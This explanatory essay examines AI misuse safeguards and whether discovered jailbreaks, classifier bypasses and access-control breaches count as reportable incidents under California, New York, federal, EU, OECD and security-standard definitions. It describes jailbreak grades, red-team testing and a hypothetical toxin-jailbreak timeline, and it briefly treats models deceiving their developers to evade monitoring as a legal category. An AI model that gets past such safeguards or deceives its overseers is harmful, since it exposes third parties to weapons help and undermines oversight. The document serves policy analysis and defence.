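# Discovered failures of AI misuse safeguards, and whether they count as incidents

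## What misuse safeguards are and how their failures come to light

Misuse safeguards are measures AI developers take to stop people from getting dangerous help from their models. They become more necessary as models become more capable. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, can help a laboratory develop a vaccine or a bank find security flaws in its software. Much of the same knowledge would also help someone spread a disease or break into the bank. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of large AI developers, concentrates on misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

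Researchers can measure some of this help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). People with a feasible protocol may still fail in the laboratory, but the protocol is the sort of help that developers want to withhold from those who might misuse it.

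### Four layers of protection

Refusal training happens before anyone outside the company uses the model. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, then reward it for answers that follow their rules, as graded by people or other AI systems. This changes how the model tends to respond but leaves its underlying knowledge in place. A model that refuses a plain request may therefore comply when the user rewords it, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful training examples were enough to undo the refusals. Stronger refusal training, however, also makes the model start refusing ordinary medical questions.

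A safety classifier is a separate automated system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which the developer Anthropic released in June 2026, had classifiers for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. When one of them fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Every classifier misses some dangerous requests and blocks some harmless ones, and tuning it to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

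Access controls govern who may use a model, or a less restricted version of it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was offered only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. These defenders can do work that the public version blocks, but much of the protection then depends on checking identities and on the security habits of every organisation with access.

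Monitoring of past use is the slowest layer. Developers search stored logs for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an attack spread over many conversations, and can then ban the account. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for this purpose on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including from business customers. Companies with confidential data dislike such rules. With the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers go without retention until it could offer a system that keeps the logs in storage the customer controls.

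Developers combine these layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes, an approach known as defence in depth. If two layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one dangerous request in a hundred would get past both. But attackers look for wording that both layers miss, so multiplying the error rates does not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

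Extra layers make an attack take more work. The AI Security Institute tested the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public, while getting past the later system's took more than seven hours and a new method. The comparison measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

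A real flaw in one layer of safeguards can still be hard to exploit, because the work of developing an attack can give the attacker away. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, developing the attacks that succeeded late in the testing triggered many automatic flags. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concludes that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker at that stage and led to a ban.

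All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove its refusal training, and switch off the classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded.

### Jailbreaks and their grades

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. People use the word for anything from getting a chatbot to reveal its standing instructions, which Anthropic publishes anyway, to a method for extracting help with cyberattacks on demand. The industry has no agreed scale for distinguishing such cases, as Anthropic acknowledged when it proposed a draft scale in the summer of 2026.

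Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) offers a simpler set of grades. The company published it on 30 June, as it brought the model back from a shutdown that followed a reported bypass. Anthropic was defending its own product and stood to gain from a scheme with a mild category at the bottom. The distinctions are still useful, and they start from a design choice that outsiders rarely see.

A classifier cannot separate dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones that resemble them. This band of extra blocked requests is the safety margin. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. A user who pasted in blood test results in June 2026 and asked what they meant was asking a harmless question, but could easily have received an answer from the weaker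 model instead. Anthropic narrowed the margin in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests.

If the same user had found a trick that made Fable 5 itself explain the blood test, the trick would have beaten a safeguard, because the classifier would have failed to fire when it should have. But the user would have gained nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It also counts some intrusions into ambiguous territory as minor, provided they stop short of the core behaviours it means to block, so the category has no sharp boundary. In cybersecurity, ambiguous territory includes looking for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that an attacker could exploit and a defender would want to fix.

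A narrow harmful jailbreak produces only one specific thing that the developer meant to block. For example, a prompt might produce one kind of malicious program but be useless for the other steps of an attack. Anthropic rates such jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. This reasoning holds for attacks with many steps, but less well where a single answer is enough to cause the harm. The draft scale that Anthropic published afterwards lets graders raise the rating for an output that is severe enough by itself, such as a previously undiscovered critical vulnerability in widely used software.

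A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. "Universal" means that it works across many requests to a given model, and it need not work on any other model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Xander Davies likens it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a real project would take. He distinguishes this from a model once saying something toxic. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because somebody planning an attack needs a method that keeps working from one question to the next.

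The grade of a bypass depends on which requests the developer has chosen to block, and developers change those choices. Fable 5 blocked many requests to look for software vulnerabilities, including some that other tools could already find. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, although Anthropic still blocks it from writing code to exploit them. A prompting trick that counted as a bypass in June could therefore be unnecessary by autumn, even if the user learns the same thing.

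### Who finds the failures, and when

Developers are the first to look for failures in their safeguards. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's staff attacked its classifiers, partly with an automated attacker that made hundreds of attempts at a task and started again whenever a classifier stopped it. Internal testers know how the system works, which helps them but can also make them miss its faults, so developers pay for outside help as well. Specialist firms test under contract, and bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under stated terms, attract a larger and more varied group of testers. Anthropic reported at the launch that a bounty on Fable 5 had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, and that the outside firms had found none on long tasks either. AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial testing window.

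Government institutes also test safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, work with developers under voluntary agreements. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institutes aim to give governments a better understanding of the risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. The companies give them extensive access in return. OpenAI provided AISI with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and model versions without some of the usual guardrails, and let it see the reasoning of its monitoring systems. OpenAI also switched off the bans that would have ended an ordinary user's attempts.

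AISI used that access to file more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, according to OpenAI. The access makes the findings harder to interpret. It lets testers uncover in weeks what an outsider might never find, so a criminal could not necessarily have found the failures AISI demonstrates. Testing for only a few weeks also does not show that a patient attacker would fail.

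Much of this work takes place before release, when a developer can fix a flaw before the public can use it, but it continues after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI and CAISI found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards, because patching that single method would have left related ones open. A flaw found after release can be used until it is fixed, and other people may have found it too.

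Independent researchers mostly come in at this later stage, because they can test only models they can access. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation, put four released models through the same attacks and estimated what a reliable jailbreak of each would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these estimates varied more than a hundredfold, with no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. Such researchers have no contractual obligations to the developer. They may also be unable to report what they find, because many developers offer outsiders no way to report a jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*.

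### The failures in question, and what to call them

Three kinds of failure recur in the cases of 2025 and 2026. A universal jailbreak defeats both the refusal training and the classifiers for a whole range of requests. A classifier bypass gets dangerous material past one layer, though the other layers may still stop it. These two kinds overlap, since a universal jailbreak of a model with good classifiers has to include a way past them. The third kind is a bypass caused by a configuration fault, which takes no clever prompting. For example, AISI reported to OpenAI that some of its products were configured in ways that let malicious content in or out without triggering any moderation.

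A broken access control differs from other faults because the model's refusals and classifiers may work as the developer intended. Someone instead reaches a version with fewer of these safeguards, or a model that the developer had not meant them to use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack post, describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day of its limited release.

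In that case, people without permission had already used the gap. The terms for such cases need to be exact. A discovered failure is one that testers, researchers or the developer have found, with no known harmful use. Exploitation begins when someone other than a good-faith tester uses the failure, whether or not harm follows. Completed misuse is exploitation that harms people, property or systems. Hardly anyone would dispute that completed misuse is an incident. A discovered failure is harder to classify, because the safeguard has demonstrably not worked but the only people known to have got past it were trying to help.

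If a tester finds a universal jailbreak, a classifier bypass or a broken access control in a frontier model, and nobody knows of any harmful use, it may be unclear whether an incident has happened and whether the finder or the developer must report the flaw. These questions can have different answers, because a government could require reports of flaws that it doesn't classify as incidents.

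## The legal phrase "critical failure of technical controls" and what became of it

Legislators in California and New York drafted rules that would have required AI developers to report certain failures of their safeguards, but neither state's law now contains such a rule. The wording comes from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. Its final text would have required developers to tell the state's Attorney General within 72 hours about any "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. One of these was "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls".

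Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, quotes the message. California's next bill left out the phrase "critical failure of technical controls", while New York's bill kept it for another year.

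### New York's clause, word by word

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a bill with a definition very close to California's. The New York State Senate's print S6953-A defines a "safety incident" as an incident that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and belongs to one of four kinds:

- a frontier model acting on its own in a way that no user requested;
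- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorised access to them;
- "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", including controls on who can modify the model;
- "unauthorized use of a frontier model".

The Legislature passed an amended version on 12 June 2025. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that version kept all four kinds and added any known incident of critical harm. The law firm Willkie (2025) summarises the opening of the definition in the same way. Harm was therefore enough for a report, but so was evidence of increased risk.

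Suppose a bounty hunter finds a universal jailbreak that reliably gets a released model to answer questions about making a biological weapon. The developer reproduces it the same afternoon, searches its logs and finds no sign that anyone else has used it. Under the passed bill, the developer would have had 72 hours to decide whether this was a safety incident and, if so, to report it to the state.

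Parts of the clause's wording support a duty to report. Refusal training and safety classifiers are plainly technical controls, and the clause covered "any" such controls. Its only example was controls on modifying a model, and a lawyer for the developer might point out that these concern people who alter the model rather than prompt it. But the word "including" normally introduces an example without limiting the rule to it, and theft of the weights already had its own clause.

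The definition of critical harm also suits this case. It required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, caused in one of two ways. The first was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which covers the bounty hunter's jailbreak. The second was a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A jailbreak that helps a human hacker one step at a time fits the second poorly, because the human is directing the work. New York's clause would therefore have treated biology and cybersecurity jailbreaks differently, even if they defeated the same classifiers. A jailbreak that only made Fable 5 explain a blood test would have fallen outside the definition.

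The passed version added conditions for harm that another person inflicts. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be something that reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced. A developer that knew about a universal jailbreak and did not fix it would have found it harder to argue that misuse was unforeseeable.

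The "demonstrable evidence" test is fairly easy to meet for a jailbreak that the developer can reproduce, but the evidence has to concern the risk of critical harm. A transcript shows that the model answered, but not that the answers were correct or that a novice could have acted on them. A developer could have accepted the jailbreak as real and still disputed that it raised the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

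The baseline for the increase in risk is also unclear. If the weakness had been there since the model's release, the danger was arguably no greater on the day of the report than on the day before. On another reading, the baseline is the risk the developer believed it was running, and the jailbreak is evidence that this estimate was too low. New York's wording gives the second reading some support, because it required only that an incident provide evidence of increased risk, whereas SB 1047 required that the incident itself increase the risk.

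"Incident" causes more trouble, because the bill defined a safety incident as a kind of incident but never defined "incident" itself. The developer's report had to give the date of the incident. Unlike a theft, a flaw could be dated in at least two ways, from the day the developer released the model or from the day somebody found the flaw. The 72-hour deadline avoided part of this difficulty because it ran from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

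The bill also left "critical" undefined, and the word could have at least three meanings. It might mean that every layer of protection failed. The bounty hunter's jailbreak would then not qualify if monitoring would have caught a real attacker, as OpenAI believed its own monitoring would have during AISI's 2025 tests. It might mean the failure of a control that the other protections depend on, in which case a developer that relies mainly on its classifiers would have to report when they fail. Or it might mean a failure that could lead to critical harm. That reading would make the word redundant, because the definition's opening already requires evidence of such a risk, and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect.

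The clause on unauthorised use would probably not have covered the bounty hunter, who had the developer's permission to attack the model. It would have applied more naturally to a stranger who used the same prompts in breach of the developer's terms. SB 1047 covered unauthorised use only where it caused or materially enabled critical harm, but New York dropped that condition. The group that reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would fit New York's wording without any argument about what "critical" means, although the developer would still have to find evidence of an increased risk.

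The clause probably covered a universal jailbreak that reliably gave accurate help with a biological weapon and got past every layer of protection. It probably left out most narrow jailbreaks, and developers would have had to guess about the many cases in between. The bill's penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, gave developers a reason to report when in doubt. No court or regulator had to settle these questions, because New York replaced the definition before it took effect.

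### How the phrase dropped out

California had dropped the phrase by the summer of 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was sponsoring SB 53, a narrower bill that relied mainly on transparency. The Assembly committee's July analysis lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the bill's 8 July version, and none is a failure of controls.

A second round of cuts followed in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's new analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes several changes made to the bill to address opponents' concerns. One restricted certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Safeguard failures were already missing from the bill in July, and this change mainly affected stolen weights and loss of control.

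The table compares the July draft with the law Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The text of the law comes from the legal database Counsel Stack. The last column shows the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from that summer that borrows California's structure.

| Kind of incident | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Always counts | Counts only if death or bodily injury results | Always counts |
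| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always counts |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Counts, except in tests designed to produce it | Also has to show materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 as signed |

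New York then followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the basis of chapter amendments, which are changes that the governor and Legislature agree on at signing and the Legislature passes later. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, covers the amending bill, A9449, and describes its definition of a critical safety incident as identical to California's. The bill removed the clauses on control failures and unauthorised use.

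The same chart also lists "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk as a requirement of the RAISE Act. That wording also appears in the edition on the June text and does not fit the new definition, so it looks like a leftover. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, while California allows 15 days to report the same short list of events. Developers will report to New York's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

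### Does a jailbreak fit California's definition?

The definition both states now share does not mention users getting past safeguards. A discovered jailbreak could still count if it fit one of the four kinds of incident. The bounty hunter's biological jailbreak is a good test case because it is about as serious as a discovered failure can be.

The clause on model weights doesn't cover jailbreaking a model or getting into a restricted one through a borrowed account, because neither involves copying, altering or seeing the weights. Even theft of the weights would count only once somebody had been hurt.

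Harm from a catastrophic risk is closer in subject matter. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers harm through "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, which the jailbreak seems to unlock. But the reportable event is the harm itself, and a discovered failure has caused no known harm. A developer could therefore conclude that a jailbreak creates a catastrophic risk under the law and still have no incident to report.

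Two details would exclude some jailbreaks even from that category. Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a jailbreak that yields only textbook material creates no such risk. Cyberattacks count only when the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so the definition does not clearly cover a jailbroken model that writes malicious code for a person who then runs the attack, however much damage the attack might do.

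Loss of control is undefined. The phrase more naturally describes a model that nobody is directing than one that answers a user's questions despite being trained to refuse them. But the developer has in some sense lost control of the second model too, so the phrase arguably covers both. The distinction makes no practical difference in California, because the loss of control must also cause death or bodily injury.

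Only the deception clause can apply when no harm has occurred. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user deceives the model or a classifier, so the clause doesn't apply.

The clause is harder to apply to less ordinary attacks that get the model itself to disguise its answers so that a classifier doesn't recognise them. The model is then arguably using a deceptive technique against its developer, and the clause doesn't require the deception to be the model's own idea. But the clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which would exempt much professional testing and perhaps a bounty programme. The behaviour must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could make a case for reporting such an attack if it came from a real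 user, but lawmakers seem to have been thinking of models that scheme against their developers.

SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it speeds up some reports without requiring developers to report any additional kinds of event, such as a dangerous jailbreak that no one has used yet. The bounty hunter's jailbreak remains outside California's incident rules, and it will remain outside New York's when the RAISE Act takes effect.

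### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a discussion draft that gave developers 15 days to report most incidents (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The July text shortens this to 72 hours after a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

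The bill drops California's requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury, but it does not bring back the clause on failed controls. Loss of control is again undefined. The argument that a universal jailbreak amounts to loss of control would matter more here than in California, because no one has to be hurt, but it still seems weak. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control" of its developer or user, which suggests that the drafters were concerned with the model's behaviour, not with a user who persuades it not to refuse.

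Under the bill, help with developing a cyber weapon can also count as a catastrophic risk, like help with biological or nuclear weapons, provided the help is not publicly available. This would cover many of the jailbreaks that California excludes because a human is directing the attack. But the developer would still have an incident to report only after the risk had turned into harm.

The government could also learn of a discovered jailbreak through another part of the bill. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the government licenses. At least every six months, the assessor would judge whether the developer's protections were adequate, which the bill takes to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

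If new information convinced the assessor that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the assessor would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would then have seven days to describe its corrective actions to the assessor, and the assessor another seven to give an opinion on them. The discovery of a universal jailbreak could overturn a finding that safeguards are adequate, and nobody would have to decide whether it was an "incident". If the assessor thought the problem posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict use of the model.

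Developers must give the assessor the records it asks for, but the reporting provisions do not require them to report each new jailbreak unprompted. An assessor that had not heard about the bounty hunter's finding would have no reason to reconsider its judgement. Smaller frontier developers would have no such assessor.

None of this is law. The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said on 17 September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He suggested that the House might combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass it by the end of the session in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Saxena, the wider package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) under federal rules. The federal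 definition of an incident could then matter more than the states' definitions.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act also ties reporting to harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A classifier that fails to stop a dangerous request has arguably malfunctioned, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include harm that a user causes with the model's help. But the malfunction must have led to one of the listed outcomes, so a failure with no known harmful use does not qualify.

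The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the research organisation METR's guide for AI laboratory staff, lists the code's reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They report to the European AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models.

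A cybersecurity breach is the only item on that list that doesn't describe an injury or loss in the outside world. Kodama and Chen give the theft of model weights as an example. A jailbreak through the ordinary chat window is a poor match, because the user has not broken into the developer's systems. An intrusion that gave someone access to a restricted model would fit better, although people could still dispute whether the breach was serious.

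### How an authority may hear of it anyway

Developers who don't have to report a safeguard failure as an incident may still have to disclose it under other duties. In California, large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the measures they apply, how they review whether those measures are adequate, and how they use outside testers. Kodama and Chen point out that developers are legally bound by the commitments they make in these frameworks and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

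A developer that promised in its framework to tell the state about every universal jailbreak would therefore have to do so. But no developer has to make that promise, and one that did could later amend its framework, provided it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. A jailbreak doesn't by itself show that a developer has broken its framework. Most commitments are to take certain actions, such as testing safeguards and responding to the findings, and a developer can do all of that and still miss a flaw.

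Transparency reports provide information more regularly. A large developer in California must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report could well include a universal jailbreak that AISI or a contractor found before release, though the summary can be brief and the developer may remove details to protect public safety or its own security. A jailbreak found a week after release might not appear until the next model's report, by which time the developer may have fixed it. New York's Act has essentially the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

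The European Code comes closer to a continuing duty. Signatories give the AI Office a model report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and they must update it when they have reasonable grounds to think the justification has been materially undermined. If the justification relied on classifiers that a bounty hunter has just defeated, the developer would probably have to update the report. But the developer makes that judgement first, and it could reasonably decide that a flaw it fixed within hours had not materially undermined the justification.

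California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Suppose a company announced at launch that its testers had found no universal jailbreak. The law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so the bounty hunter's later discovery would not make that announcement unlawful. Repeating it to customers a month after the discovery would be much riskier. The rule doesn't require the company to announce that its safeguards have failed.

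California separately protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have protected contractors too, and barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from informing the Attorney General. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This matters for safeguard failures in particular because outside testers working under confidentiality agreements often find them.

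The bounty hunter could also write to the state directly. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and New York must do the same. A report has to explain why the event qualifies as one, which the finder of an unused jailbreak would struggle to do. California officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

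## Flaw, hazard, near miss or incident: what kind of thing a discovered failure is

Most laws on AI incidents leave out an unused jailbreak because it has hurt nobody. More simply, it may also fall outside them because an incident happens at a particular time, while a weakness in a safeguard is a condition of the system, like a crack in a bridge, and lasts until somebody repairs it.

The difference between a flaw and an incident affects what developers can do and what regulators would count. A developer can repair a flaw before it harms anyone, but can only respond to an incident. One flaw can also lead to many incidents. If a hundred people use the same jailbreak, the developer still has one flaw to fix, but it is unclear how many incidents have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether repeats of the same failure should count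 once or many times, and find no settled answer.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that reports of risks piled up in the review queue of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, because its definition of an incident required that a risk had turned into harm. One report described small changes to street signs that could fool machine-learning software. The editors did not count it as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. They created a second category, the "issue", for alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected.

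### Hazards and incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also draws its main line at harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be:

- injury to people or their health;
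- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the harm need only be something the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to".

A circumstance can be a hazard even if nothing has happened. Perset and Aranda add that hazards can be elements of a system's design, training or operating context. A classifier with a gap fits that description if the gap could plausibly lead to harm despite the other layers of protection.

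The same paper classes near misses, meaning events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. An unnoticed gap in a classifier and a narrowly averted poisoning therefore belong to the same category. The OECD does class some hazards as "serious", but this depends on how bad the harm would be, not on how close it came to happening.

The OECD's idea of harm is also broad. Perset and Aranda count financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. If newspapers reported a jailbreak and customers left the developer, a literal reader could call that an AI incident, even if nobody had used the model for anything dangerous. The drafters probably did not intend the classification of a safeguard failure to depend on its press coverage.

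### How near a near miss has to be

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. What counts as a near miss then depends almost entirely on how broadly one reads "could".

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) is stricter. It defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something independent of the system prevented it. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard contained the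 problem.

This rule has an odd result for defence in depth. If a would-be poisoner gets past a model's classifier, but the developer's monitoring flags the conversation and bans him before he has anything usable, the database would usually not record near harm, because monitoring is a built-in safeguard. If the monitoring missed him and a chemical supplier refused his order, the database could record near harm. A developer trying to learn how well its layers work would want to study both cases, and would learn more from the first about the classifier and the monitoring together.

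Other schemes count near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, which covers sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies or crises that become public and cause "or potentially" cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the question as a choice for whoever sets up a reporting system. How far a risk has materialised is one of seven dimensions in its framework, which also covers who submits reports and whether they can stay anonymous.

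### What the security standards count

Definitions from computer security put less weight on harm. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out three levels for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. The third level is an incident, which they define as in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA).

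Under FISMA, an event is an incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a computer system "without lawful authority", either already or "imminently". It need not have caused harm. An event also counts if it violates law, security policies or acceptable use policies, or poses an imminent threat of such a violation.

The words "without lawful authority" seem to exempt authorised testers. Someone who attacks a model with the developer's permission has authority and is not breaking the developer's policies. In one of the guide's examples of an incident, an attacker identifies a new vulnerability in network equipment and exploits it to gain unauthorised access. None of the guide's examples involves only identifying a vulnerability.

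Other definitions in use are looser. NIST's glossary includes one from FIPS 200, a federal security standard, that covers anything that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" a system. It has no reference to authority, so its wording does not exempt a tester. Another, from the international systems engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, allows an incident to be an anomalous or unexpected "condition, or situation". That would arguably make an undiscovered gap an incident, leaving no separate word for someone exploiting it. An older entry, NIST's *cybersecurity incident*, applies when an organisation has determined that an event affected it in a way that required response and recovery. A tester's report might meet that definition if it forced a developer to withdraw a model.

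None of these definitions suits jailbreaks well. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that conventional security reporting assumes an attacker exploits a system and its operator is harmed. When someone jailbreaks a model to get help with weapons, they exploit the developer's system, but the people in danger are third parties. The developer's data may remain secret and intact, and its service may run as usual.

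The part of the FISMA definition about acceptable use policies fits better, because developers' terms forbid users from seeking help with weapons. But a user breaks those terms by making the request, whether or not a classifier blocks it. Applied literally, this part would count thousands of blocked attempts as incidents, so it cannot distinguish a safeguard that failed from one that worked.

### One bypass in six stages

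An imaginary case illustrates the differences. On 2 March, a developer releases a model with an unnoticed gap in its biology classifier. On 10 April, a tester in the developer's bug bounty finds that requests worded in a certain way do not trigger the classifier. The next day she uses the gap to get accurate instructions for producing a toxin, and reports it.

On 4 May, before the developer has fixed the gap, another researcher publishes the method. A student tries it on 9 May out of curiosity, gets the same instructions, and closes the window. The developer's later fix is incomplete, and in July somebody uses the method to poison people.

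| Stage | OECD | AI Incident Database | FISMA definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: the gap exists, unknown | Hazard | Nothing to record | Not an incident |
| 10 April: the tester finds it | Hazard | Issue, once public | Not an incident |
| 11 April: the tester obtains dangerous text | Hazard | Issue, once public | Not an incident |
| 4 May: the method is published | Hazard | Issue | Arguably an incident, as an imminent threat |
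| 9 May: a student uses it harmlessly | Hazard, arguably a near miss | Issue | Probably an incident, as a policy violation |
| July: people are poisoned | Incident | Incident | Incident |

Under the OECD's definition, the gap is a hazard from the day of release until July, although nobody can record it as one until April. One could call the student's use a near miss, since a different person with the same text might have hurt someone, but near misses are hazards too.

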